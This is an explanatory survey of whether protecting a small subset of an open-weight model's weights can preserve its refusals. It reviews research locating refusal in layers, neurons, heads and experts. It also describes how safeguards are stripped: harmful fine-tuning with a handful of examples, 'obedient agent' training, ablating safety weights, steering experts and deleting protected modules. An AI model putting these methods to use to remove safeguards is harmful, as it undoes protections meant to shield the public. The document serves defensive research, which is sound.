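# Can protecting a subset of weights secure a model whose other weights are editable?

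## What it means to protect some weights and leave the rest editable

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its responses depend on its weights, billions of numbers that its developer set by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an interface, while others publish them for anyone to download. Models with published weights are called open-weight models, a more accurate term than "open source" according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because most of their developers don't release the training code and data.

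A partially protected release is a proposed compromise in which users can change most of the model's weights (the editable weights), while the provider tries to keep a small subset (the protected weights) out of their reach. The provider hopes that the model's safeguards depend on the protected weights and so survive any changes users make to the rest.

Developers have reason to want this because open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to underserved languages and audit it independently, but also reduce the developer's control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) weighs these benefits against that loss. A host can monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access and update safeguards, but cannot do any of this for a copy that somebody has already downloaded. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could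 fine-tune away its open models' refusals, and that OpenAI could not add mitigations or revoke access afterwards. Licence terms are a weak substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade. It argues for tiers of release, with openness depending on demonstrated safety.

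*OML* (2024) objects to closed access because the service's owner can filter inputs, modify outputs or change the model without the user's consent, and it calls the trade-off between access and control unnecessary. If it worked, a release that kept one safeguard fixed and left everything else open would partly address the complaints about both open and closed access.

### The parts of a transformer

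Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts in the order the computation uses them. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (or feed-forward) block. In the attention block, the query and key projections determine how much each earlier token counts, and the value and output projections determine what information the block carries over from it. The MLP processes each token separately, multiplying its vector by one matrix, applying a non-linear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. Normalisation rescales the vector before each block. After the last layer, an output matrix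 called the "unembedding" converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities.

Leaving out normalisation, one layer computes

x′ = x + Attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Information that a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it, and the paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information by adding its negative. So a protected layer may still add its signal to refuse while a later, editable layer subtracts it.

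OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gives a sense of proportion. It has 36 layers and a residual stream of 2,880 numbers per token. Of its 116.8 billion weights, 114.7 billion belong to the MLPs, 0.96 billion to attention, and 1.16 billion to the embedding and output matrices together. A provider could protect every attention weight in this model and still leave more than 99% of the weights editable. (The model is a "mixture of experts", with 128 alternative MLPs per layer, of which each token uses four. In the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with 32 per layer, the MLP share is about 91%.)

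### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer numbers. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, training keeps W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), where r is much smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer then computes Wx + BAx, which is the same as replacing W with W + BA. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. For a square matrix 2,880 on a side, r = 8 means training 46,080 numbers rather than 8.3 million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the trainable share can be as small as 0.01%. After training, the user can add BA to W to get an ordinary model of the original size.

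Descriptions of LoRA call W "frozen", which can mislead, because the person doing the training freezes W to save memory and can unfreeze it at any time. LoRA also shows that keeping a matrix unchanged does not prevent changes to what the layer computes. Someone who cannot alter W but controls the program around it can still add BAx to its output.

### Refusing and not knowing

A model may fail to help with a harmful request because it refuses or because it does not know how. Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse, and the knowledge can remain in the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures refusal and knowledge separately. It measures refusal by how often a model complies with open-ended requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It measures knowledge by the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 related but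 generally benign questions, which models rarely refuse. It then multiplies the compliance rate by the accuracy to estimate "effective dangerous capability". This is a rough proxy, because a model that picks the right option may not be able to give workable instructions.

A hypothetical model that answers 70% of the test correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests scores 3.5%, the product of the two. If compliance rises to 95%, the score becomes 66.5%, though the model has learned nothing new about weapons. Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards from real models, in one setting by fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They found that the gap between the scores before and after removal widens as models get larger, because larger models have more knowledge for refusal training to hide.

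What a protected subset can do depends on which weights it includes and what knowledge the released model contains. If the subset includes only the weights that produce refusals, it can limit how often the model complies with harmful requests, and the attacker has to find another way to get the editable weights to produce an answer they already contain. If the released model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to supply it.

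### The recovery bound

Some way of scoring all this is necessary. Write E for the editable weights and P for the protected ones. Let H measure how harmful the model's answers are, and U how useful it is on ordinary tasks. The recovery bound is the highest harmful score that an attacker can reach within a budget B by changing only E, while usefulness stays above a floor u:

R(B) = max H(E′, P), over every E′ that the attacker can reach from E within budget B and that satisfies U(E′, P) ≥ u.

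(B is the budget, not the matrix B in LoRA.) If R stays low even when the budget is generous, the protection works. If R comes close to what the attacker would get with every weight editable, protecting P achieves almost nothing, however well the provider guards it.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the case where every weight is editable. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences trained into them. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations. They kept the run with the most harmful answers among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10%. StrongREJECT, an automated grader, scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. The worst case exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models, so a partially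 protected release has to keep its worst-case score below roughly that level to do better.

The floor on usefulness is needed because an attack that only maximises harmfulness can make the model much less capable. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the floor, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. Such a model agrees to any request but is probably not much help with it. A defence can also score well by making the model less useful. One called TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against about 0.45 for the undefended one. The floor should therefore be set relative to the model that users would have had without the defence.

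The attacker's budget matters at least as much. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and it held Qwen3-8B's harmful score to 0.07. Under full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every configuration they tried ended with a score of 0.82 or higher. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about defences against distillation (training one model to imitate another's outputs). Whether such a defence counts as effective depends on how many queries, how much data and what kind of access the evaluator gives the attacker.

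The choice of units can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even an attack needing thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Any experiment can only underestimate R(B), since its result is the best attack that somebody tried.

### Four things that "protected" can mean

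A provider who calls some weights protected may mean that an attacker cannot change them (integrity), cannot read them (confidentiality), cannot remove or bypass them, or cannot train them without substantial resources. A method can offer one of these protections without the others.

Four methods for protecting weights come up repeatedly. Freezing leaves the chosen weights out of training updates. Hardening trains them so that later fine-tuning works poorly; *Structured access* (2022) lists a technique that makes a network "extremely sensitive" to changes in its weights. Hardware enclosure puts some layers inside a trusted execution environment, which runs code and holds data where the machine's owner can't reach them. With encryption, the developer ships weights that are useless without a key. In *SECNEURON* (2025), for example, individual neurons are encrypted, and each deployer can decrypt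 only those that an access policy allows.

| Method | Stops changes? | Stops reading? | Stops removal or bypass? | Makes training costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Only if the provider runs the training | No | Only if the provider runs the model | No |
| Hardening | No | No | No | Yes, if it works |
| Hardware enclosure | Yes | Yes, though users can query the part | Only if a substitute is hard to build | Yes for the original, not necessarily for a substitute |
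| Encryption | Yes, without the key | Yes, without the key | No, if the model runs well enough without the part | Yes, until decryption |

All four are weakest against removal and bypass. An attacker may be able to collect an enclosed layer's inputs and outputs and train a replacement, even if the layer itself stays secret and intact. Encrypting neurons does little to stop an attacker if the model can work without them. These protections can also affect whether a model counts as open. Casper and colleagues point out that a model split between the user's machine and a server, or locked to particular hardware, is not open-weight in the traditional sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently. They treat such arrangements as possible steps towards a full release.

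### A service and a download

How much protection freezing weights provides depends on who runs the training. In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and hosts the result. The provider can exclude any layer from the update, and the customer cannot override that choice. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes this kind of adaptation as more restrictive and more costly than working with open weights, and limited by the developer's implementation. That limit is useful to a developer who wants to protect the model. The provider can also filter the data or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues observe that defences applied during or after fine-tuning assume this central control, and they focus on defences that the developer builds in before release.

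Once someone has downloaded the weights, "frozen" is a setting in their training script, which they can change or leave out. The service can keep P fixed, but customers still change E with every example they upload, and R(B) still has to be measured.

### The threat model of the partially protected release

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explicitly describe the attacker that a partially protected release is supposed to withstand. They define this setting, which they call "partially protected open-weight" (PPOW), to propose a gate that blocks the training signal from harmful examples. The provider leaves most weights trainable and preserves a small safety-critical subset by "provider-side hardening", which covers freezing the weights, encrypting them, structurally entangling them with the rest of the network, or fusing them with neighbouring computation at deployment.

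The attacker sees the released architecture and fully controls training of the exposed weights, including the data, the optimiser and the pipeline. The attacker trains these weights on a set of harmful questions and answers to minimise the ordinary training loss, while the protected weights stay fixed. The attack succeeds if the model gives harmful answers to prompts it previously handled safely and does at least as well as before on benign benchmarks. In the recovery bound, the floor u is the released model's own performance.

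Huang and colleagues consider only supervised fine-tuning by an attacker with a small budget, on the order of one 80 GB GPU and about 100 harmful samples. They claim nothing about other ways of optimising the model. Their reason for assuming a small budget is that a much richer attacker could train or repurpose a separate harmful model, which would make protecting this one less relevant. That seems fair for an attacker with a laboratory's resources. It is less convincing for the many attackers who could obtain 10,000 examples but not a new model.

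Huang and colleagues also exclude any attack that requires deleting, bypassing, replacing or independently retraining the protected component, because they argue that such attacks take substantially more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They support this assumption with a theoretical discussion of one possible design, in which the provider fuses the safeguard with adjacent layers so that removing it would require reconstruction or retraining. But where the protected part is a separate module in a downloaded file, deleting it may take only a few lines of code, and an adaptive attacker (one who knows how the defence works and plans around it) would presumably try that before training anything. They treat the fine-tuning service as a special case in which the provider's stronger control makes the assumption easier to satisfy. For a downloaded model, the defence needs a mechanism that keeps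 P in place even if the attacker tries to remove it.

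## Where refusal is computed inside a language model

To protect a small subset of weights, a provider first has to choose which ones. Localisation research looks for the layers, neurons or other parts that a behaviour depends on. For refusal, researchers usually score each part by how much it matters when a model rejects harmful requests, then disable the highest-scoring parts and check whether the model still refuses. Several groups have stopped most refusals by disabling at most a few per cent of a model, and these results are the main reason to think that partial protection could work.

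### A band of middle layers

The coarsest way to locate refusal is by whole layers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that models with safety training distinguish malicious questions from normal ones in a short run of consecutive layers near the middle. At each layer, they recorded the vector at the question's last token, because attention gathers information from the whole question there. They compared these vectors for pairs of normal questions and for pairs of one normal and one malicious question. Both kinds of pair were about equally similar in the early layers, but in the middle layers the mixed pairs became clearly less similar than the normal pairs. This gap did not appear in versions of the models without safety training, which suggests that safety training created it.

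The comparison locates the band only roughly, so they used over-refusal to find its edges. A model over-refuses when it rejects a harmless question because it contains an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. They multiplied the weights of a candidate band by a factor above 1, counted how many harmless questions the model rejected, and extended the band one layer at a time. The count should rise when the added layer contributes to refusal and fall when it doesn't, because an unrelated layer dilutes the effect.

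Baek's seminar summary of *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* lists the final bands of safety layers as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B-it and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. The Llama-3 band covers seven of the model's 32 layers and holds about 1.5 billion weights, nearly a fifth of the total.

The region's boundaries are also less certain than they appear from the numbers. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated both steps in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They found the similarity gap across ten sets of questions, but could not reproduce the original over-refusal results with GPT-4 as the judge, and three different question sets failed to identify a single band. The evidence is decent for a region where the model processes harmful and harmless questions differently, but much weaker for the exact boundaries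 that a provider would need.

One reason may be that neighbouring layers have opposing effects on refusal. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (*SLDR*, 2026) ran the same kind of test on one layer at a time, strengthening and weakening each by 10% or 20% and comparing the number of over-refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a few layers had large effects and many had almost none, and strengthening some layers made the model refuse less. Scaling a whole band adds these opposing effects together, so the total could easily change with the band's boundaries or the questions. If partial protection leaves the layers that reduce refusal editable, an attacker may be able to weaken refusal by strengthening them, without touching the layers that support it.

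### Single weights and low-rank components

The finest maps are older. In 2024, Wei, Huang and colleagues, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for individual weights in two Llama 2 chat models that served refusal and little else. (They call a single weight a "neuron", which elsewhere usually means a whole row or column of a weight matrix.) They gave each weight the score

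I(W_ij) = average of |W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij| over a set of examples,

where L is the loss, a measure of how unlikely the model finds a given response. The score estimates how much the loss would change if someone set that weight to zero. Wei and colleagues computed it once on harmful requests paired with refusals, and again on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. Their safety-critical set contains the weights in the top q% of the first ranking that are not in the top p% of the second.

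The subtraction matters because a model has to interpret a request before it can refuse it. Without it, zeroing the top weights for refusal stopped Llama-2-7B-Chat from refusing but also lowered its average accuracy on six ordinary tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. With the overlap removed, zeroing less than 3% of the weights raised the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. Less than 1% was enough when the attacker also added an adversarial suffix to the prompt or manipulated how the model samples its words. An attack counted as successful if the answer lacked stock refusal phrases, so some of those answers may have been useless.

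They then looked for low-rank components. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. For each weight matrix W, they found the output directions that carry most of the signal when the model writes refusals, and those that carry most of it when the model writes ordinary answers. If Πˢ and Πᵘ are the projections onto these two sets of directions, the part to remove is

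ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W,

which is what W contributes to refusals outside the directions that ordinary answers need. Fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, about 2.5%, were enough to break refusal. In one setting they took the six most important refusal directions and spared the 96 most important ordinary ones. The model then failed to refuse 71% of plain harmful requests and 97% of those with an adversarial suffix, and its accuracy was still 0.58. An attacker can apply this removal as a small LoRA update.

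### Neurons

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) proposed that so few weights matter because safety training only has to teach the model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a harmful request, along with a few standard ways to refuse. A two-way choice should not need many parts of the model.

To test this, they scored neurons and channels by how much their activity varied over a set of examples, scaled by the size of their outgoing weights. They scored each unit on harmful requests and on ordinary tasks, then sorted the units by the difference. The units that served only safety made up 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.4% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), removing these units raised the attack success rate from 18% to 84% in the Llama 2 model and from 29% to 93% in the Llama 3 model. Average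 accuracy on ordinary tests fell by less than four points in both. With a system prompt, the Llama 2 model still refused most harmful requests after the removal, and its attack success rate rose only to 19%, while the Llama 3 model's reached 80%.

The 1.3% covers only the exclusive units, which leaves out most of the units that refusal uses. Li and Kim classed about 71% of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat as "complex", meaning that they contribute to both safety and ordinary ability. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes a similar pattern, with sparse safety neurons that overlap heavily with the neurons for helpfulness. A provider could protect the exclusive units with little overhead, but refusal would still depend on a much larger editable part of the model.

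Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, used a stricter criterion. They measured each neuron's importance by how much the model's internal representation changed without it, and kept only the neurons that were important for every harmful query in their collection. These made up less than 1% of all parameters. Most were in the attention blocks, and the ones jointly responsible for safety were in the first several layers. The safety neurons for different languages overlapped little. If that is right, a provider who uses English queries to locate the neurons may leave refusals in Arabic or Swahili unprotected.

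### Attention heads and experts

Each attention block contains several heads, which run in parallel and can each attend to different earlier tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads in total. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones, and more than half of the classifiers were over 95% accurate. But for any given loss in the model's accuracy, removing the heads with the best classifiers broke refusal less effectively than removing the weights the researchers had isolated. Information about whether a request is harmful seems to be available throughout the model, and a part can carry that information without causing the model to refuse.

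Disabling attention heads and observing the effect is a more direct test. Li, Su and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which disabling one safety-related head multiplied the rate of harmful answers by 16. This is the most extreme concentration of refusal among the maps.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Surgery* that refusal is far more diffuse. They used attention sinks, which are tokens (often the first in the text) that draw a disproportionate share of attention. For each attention head, they measured how much attention the other tokens pay to the sink when a harmful request is followed by a harmful answer, then subtracted the amount when the same kind of request is followed by a refusal. The difference was positive for about half of the heads and negative for about half. Disabling positive heads in a fine-tuned model made it less harmful, and disabling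 negative heads made it more harmful. By this measure, refusal depends on roughly half of the model's heads, so the finding doesn't help a provider who hopes to protect only a small part of the model.

In mixture-of-experts models, refusal may also be computed in particular experts, the alternative MLPs among which a small router chooses for each token. *SAFEx* (Lai, Liao et al., 2025) looked for experts that the router chose consistently for harmful requests across repeated samples of the data. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts cut the refusal rate by 22%, which is a large effect for 0.2% of the experts, though most refusals remained. Protected experts could do little if an editable router never sent them tokens, a problem that dense models don't have. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) showed that changing which experts the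 router selected made models less safe, even though the experts' own weights were unchanged.

### How far the maps agree

All of these methods find parts whose removal damages refusal more than it damages ordinary ability, but the results are much less consistent about where those parts are. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* puts the important layers in the middle, and Zhao and colleagues put them near the start. Li and Kim found signs of safety training in every layer. They measured how far a model's internal state on a harmful request was from its state on the same request followed by the beginning of a refusal, and how far it was from its state when the request was followed by the beginning of a compliant answer. In models with safety training, the difference between these two distances was large from the earliest layers to the last.

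Findings also differ on which modules are involved. The neurons that Zhao and colleagues identified are mostly in attention blocks, whereas Wei and colleagues found that safety and ordinary ability overlap less in the MLP blocks, which would make refusal easier to isolate there.

Some of the apparent conflict probably arises because the probes measure different things. A similarity gap shows where the model's vectors for harmful and harmless questions start to differ. Scaling shows which layers shift the decision on borderline questions. Ablation shows which parts the model needs in order to refuse. A layer could easily matter on one measure and not on another.

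It is more worrying that a single method gives different answers when the examples change. Li, Su and colleagues ran several published methods on ten sets of harmful queries each. They measured overlap as the number of units in all ten resulting regions divided by the number in at least one, so that identical regions score 1. They then removed the units that also ranked as important for ordinary tasks and measured the overlap again. For Llama-2-7B-Chat they found:

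| Unit and method | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap after removing units for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, by effect on the loss (Wei and colleagues) | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Single weights, by effect on a layer's output (Wei and colleagues) | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Neurons (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.16 |

(The ranges come from different cut-offs for how many weights to include.)

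These overlaps are far above chance, since ten random selections of a few per cent of the weights would have almost nothing in common. But much of what the methods consistently find is general ability. Once the part tied to general ability is removed, no more than about a third of the region is common to all ten sets, and for neurons the share is about a sixth.

Even these figures may overstate the overlap, since nine of the ten query sets came from the same source. For neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the last of those nine reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, so the overlap seemed to be converging. When Li, Su and colleagues instead added the set from a different source last, the overlap dropped by 23.7%. They also built sets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For the single-weight methods, the regions for two kinds of harm overlapped less when the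 harms were less similar in meaning. A provider who maps refusal with one list of harmful questions may therefore protect the wrong weights for questions not on the list.

Li, Su and colleagues caution that low overlap doesn't show that a given region is useless, since two different regions might both be good places to intervene. They suggest that the parts involved in refusal may be spread out and vary with the input, or that a refusal region exists but has no sharp boundary.

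### Why finding a part is not the same as controlling refusal

Even a perfect map of where a model computes refusal would not show whether protecting those weights secures the model. In an ablation experiment, researchers disable the candidate weights P and leave the remaining weights E unchanged. If the model stops refusing, P was necessary for refusal in that model. An attacker on a partially protected release instead leaves P unchanged and edits E. The recovery bound R(B) depends on the effect of those edits, which the ablation does not test.

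A toy model shows how far apart the two can be. Say that a model refuses a request x whenever

g · s(x) > t,

where the protected weights compute s(x), a signal of how harmful the request is, and the editable weights set the gain g and a positive threshold t. Deleting s stops all refusals, so an ablation study would correctly report that s is necessary. Setting g to zero also stops all refusals, and the protected weights go on computing s(x) perfectly. Real models are much more complicated, but they have the same weakness wherever later editable layers decide what to do with a protected signal.

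A better test for sufficiency is to put the candidate part into a model that doesn't refuse and see whether the model starts refusing. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* comes closest to this. It reports that safety neurons can make a model without safety training safer, but only when they are given activations from a safety-trained model. Those activations depend on everything the safety-trained model computed up to that point, so the result provides little evidence about whether the neurons' own weights could maintain refusal in a network that an attacker has retrained. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that other neurons may take over a similar function when someone freezes a safety region, which they give as a reason such regions are hard to identify. The same flexibility would help an attacker if it let other neurons learn to comply.

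Research on factual knowledge provides some direct evidence that the best place to change a behaviour need not be where a map locates it. Causal tracing is a method for finding where a model recalls a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Researchers scramble the model's input for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer gives the right city, then restore the original internal state one layer at a time. The method locates the fact in the layer whose restoration most strongly brings back the right answer. People had used such results to justify editing facts in the layers that tracing highlighted.

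In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing where a model stores a fact helps in choosing which layer to edit. They traced facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, and edited the same facts at different layers. The tracing results were almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit. Some layers were better for editing regardless of where tracing located the particular fact, and edits often worked well in layers far from that location. Across several editing methods and several versions of the task, they found at best a weak relationship between tracing results and editing success.

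This evidence is only an analogy for refusal, because it concerns facts and GPT-J is an old model without safety training. It is still discouraging for partial protection, because the attacker chooses where to edit and has no reason to choose the layer where the provider located refusal. The direct test is to freeze the weights identified with refusal, train the others on harmful examples and measure how often the model still refuses. Researchers who have frozen such weights during fine-tuning disagree about how much it helps.

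## Which layers and modules harmful fine-tuning changes

When an attacker can train all of a model's weights, harmful fine-tuning needs very little data. Studies disagree about which layers it affects most, partly because they measure different things, and few test which layers an attack could leave unchanged and still succeed.

### How few examples remove refusal

The attack dose is the number of harmful examples in the training data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured its effect on two models with extensive safety training. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and counted the answers that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

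| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and cost less than $0.20. With ten examples, the attack on Llama updated its weights only five times. The test instructions didn't overlap with the training examples, so the models had generalised from ten examples to many kinds of harmful request. Going beyond 50 examples made little difference, so the 100 or so samples that Huang and colleagues allow their attacker are plenty against an undefended model.

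A given amount of harmful data does less damage when it is diluted with harmless data. In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, most of them from the harmless task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. With no harmful examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 1% of malicious instructions. The share rose to 14% with 50 harmful examples, 31% with 100, 72% with 200 and 79% with 400. Accuracy on the harmless task stayed at 94% or 95% throughout, so checking only that accuracy would not have revealed the increase in unsafe answers.

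Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data counteracts the attack more directly, but this only helps when a service controls the training. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals with 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%.

An attack doesn't need harmful examples. Qi and colleagues wrote ten innocuous conversations that trained the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to start its answers by agreeing. With a matching system prompt, this raised the rate of harmful responses to as much as 87% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Well-meant training also raised the rate. One pass through Alpaca, a standard set of ordinary instructions, increased it from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

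Training on one narrow topic can also make a model misbehave on unrelated ones, which researchers call "emergent misalignment". *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three such models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts from outside those topics, with eight answers to each, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. A filter for requests about weapons or crime could easily miss this kind of training data.

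Newer and larger models are no harder to attack. Hossain and colleagues used LoRA with 64 harmful examples and reached StrongREJECT scores of 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 on their 8-billion-weight counterparts. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used only a single prompt with no answer attached. Microsoft (2026) explains that the model writes several answers to the prompt, a second model scores them by how directly and fully they carry out the request, and training moves the first model towards the higher-scoring answers. TechInformed reports that the researchers tested the method on fifteen models with 7 to 20 billion weights, and that their prompt was fairly mild but the effect spread to many other kinds of harm.

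"One prompt" makes the attack sound smaller than it is, because the model generates its own training data over many rounds. The attacker's budget also includes sampling, scoring and computing time.

### Layers that change and layers that an attack needs

Comparing a model before and after unrestricted training can support the claim that an attack changed layer 10 a lot. It doesn't show that the attack had to change layer 10, though people often infer this. To support that claim, someone has to prevent the attacker from editing layer 10 and measure how much harmful behavior the attacker can still recover.

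A toy example shows why the inference fails. Suppose that a model complies once

a + 3b = 1,

where a and b are weights in two different layers and both start at zero. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the sum, so training ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The second layer has supplied 90% of the change, and anyone who measured the update would call it critical. But if the provider freezes b, the attacker can still reach the target by moving a to 1. That is ten times as far as before, so freezing b has made the attack more expensive without preventing it. (In a real model, moving a that far might also damage other abilities, in which case the floor on usefulness would limit the attack.)

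### Early layers or late ones

For *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu and colleagues calculated how sensitive the training loss on harmful answers is to each layer's output:

s_l = ‖∂L/∂e_l‖,

where L is the loss and e_l is the model's internal state (its hidden embedding) at layer l. In a 32-layer model, this value was clearly larger for the first 20 layers than for the last 10. A small nudge to the model's state in an early layer would therefore do more to change how likely the harmful answer is.

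This measure does not show where the weights will change, because a weight's gradient also depends on the layer's input, and the optimiser then rescales the gradient. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study of fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that Adam, a very common optimiser, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. A layer with a small gradient can therefore change about as much as one with a large gradient. The measure is also biased towards early layers, because any change there passes through all the layers above.

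Liu and colleagues support their interpretation with a defence that disturbs the model's internal states during refusal training, so that refusals survive later disturbances. After a later attack, the model gave unsafe answers to 14.6% of malicious instructions when they had disturbed roughly the first 20 layers, and to 23.75% when they had disturbed all 32. Because the attacker could train any layer in both cases, these results are useful for designing this defence, but we can't tell from them which layers the attack needed.

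The evidence in *Surgery* also points to the early layers. There, Liu and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning to discourage the attention pattern that they had linked to harmful answers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the penalty pushed their measure of this pattern below zero in every layer, but least in the early ones. They conclude that early layers are the hardest to keep from learning harmful content and matter more in learning it. This seems a fairly big step from a statistic about attention. The pattern may be harder to shift in early layers for reasons that have little to do with harm. Harmful data also had a modest effect on it: when the harmful share of the training data rose from zero to half, the number of heads on the "harmful" side went from 553 to 580. (The model had another defence, Lisa, during that test.)

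Liu and colleagues also compare seven earlier methods for finding safety-critical layers, and consider the results largely consistent in favouring early and middle layers. With one method, for example, disturbing modules in about the first dozen layers damaged safety most. But the results of another method, from a defence called Panacea, depended on the model. Early layers mattered most in Llama-2-7B, and middle and final layers in Gemma-2-9B. In Qwen2-7B, importance rose gradually and peaked at the last layer. A provider who used a Llama model to choose which layers to protect could therefore leave the most important layers of a Qwen model unprotected.

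Most of these methods concern the layers that refusal depends on or the layers where a particular defence works best. They don't measure how much an attack changes each layer's weights or test whether it could succeed without changing them.

### Different attacks damage different stages

In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after two separate fine-tuning attacks. One used ten openly harmful examples, and the other used the ten "obedient agent" conversations from Qi and colleagues. Both attacks raised the model's average harmfulness score from almost 1 to about 4.5 out of 5. Leong and colleagues then looked for damage at three stages: recognising that a request is harmful, starting to refuse, and finishing the refusal.

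To test recognition, the researchers took the average internal state for harmful instructions at each layer of the original model and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference is a direction that works as a simple detector, or "probe". The further a new request's state lies along it, the more likely the request is to be harmful. In the original model, the probe worked well from about layer 14 to the end. It worked almost equally well after the obedient-agent attack, so that model's internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even though it answered the harmful ones. After the openly harmful attack, the probe kept working in the middle layers but became much less accurate beyond layer 19. Those later layers may still have held the information in another form, which the probe would miss because it only measures the original model's direction.

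To study how refusals start, they measured how much each module's output directly raises or lowers the score of each possible first word. The openly harmful attack lowered the scores of typical refusal openings, such as "Sorry", by 7.0 points on average, and the obedient-agent attack lowered them by 3.9. Both raised the scores of compliant openings, such as "Here", by about 4. The MLP in the last layer contributed most to these shifts, mainly by favouring compliant openings, and attention blocks above layer 23 shifted scores in the same direction. Only the openly harmful attack made MLPs in roughly layers 18 to 23 suppress refusal words.

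Both attacks also damaged the last stage. Leong and colleagues forced the models to begin their answers with text from a genuine refusal. Even after 50 tokens of refusal text, the attacked models still produced unsafe content about half as often as with none. The obedient-agent model generally did worse.

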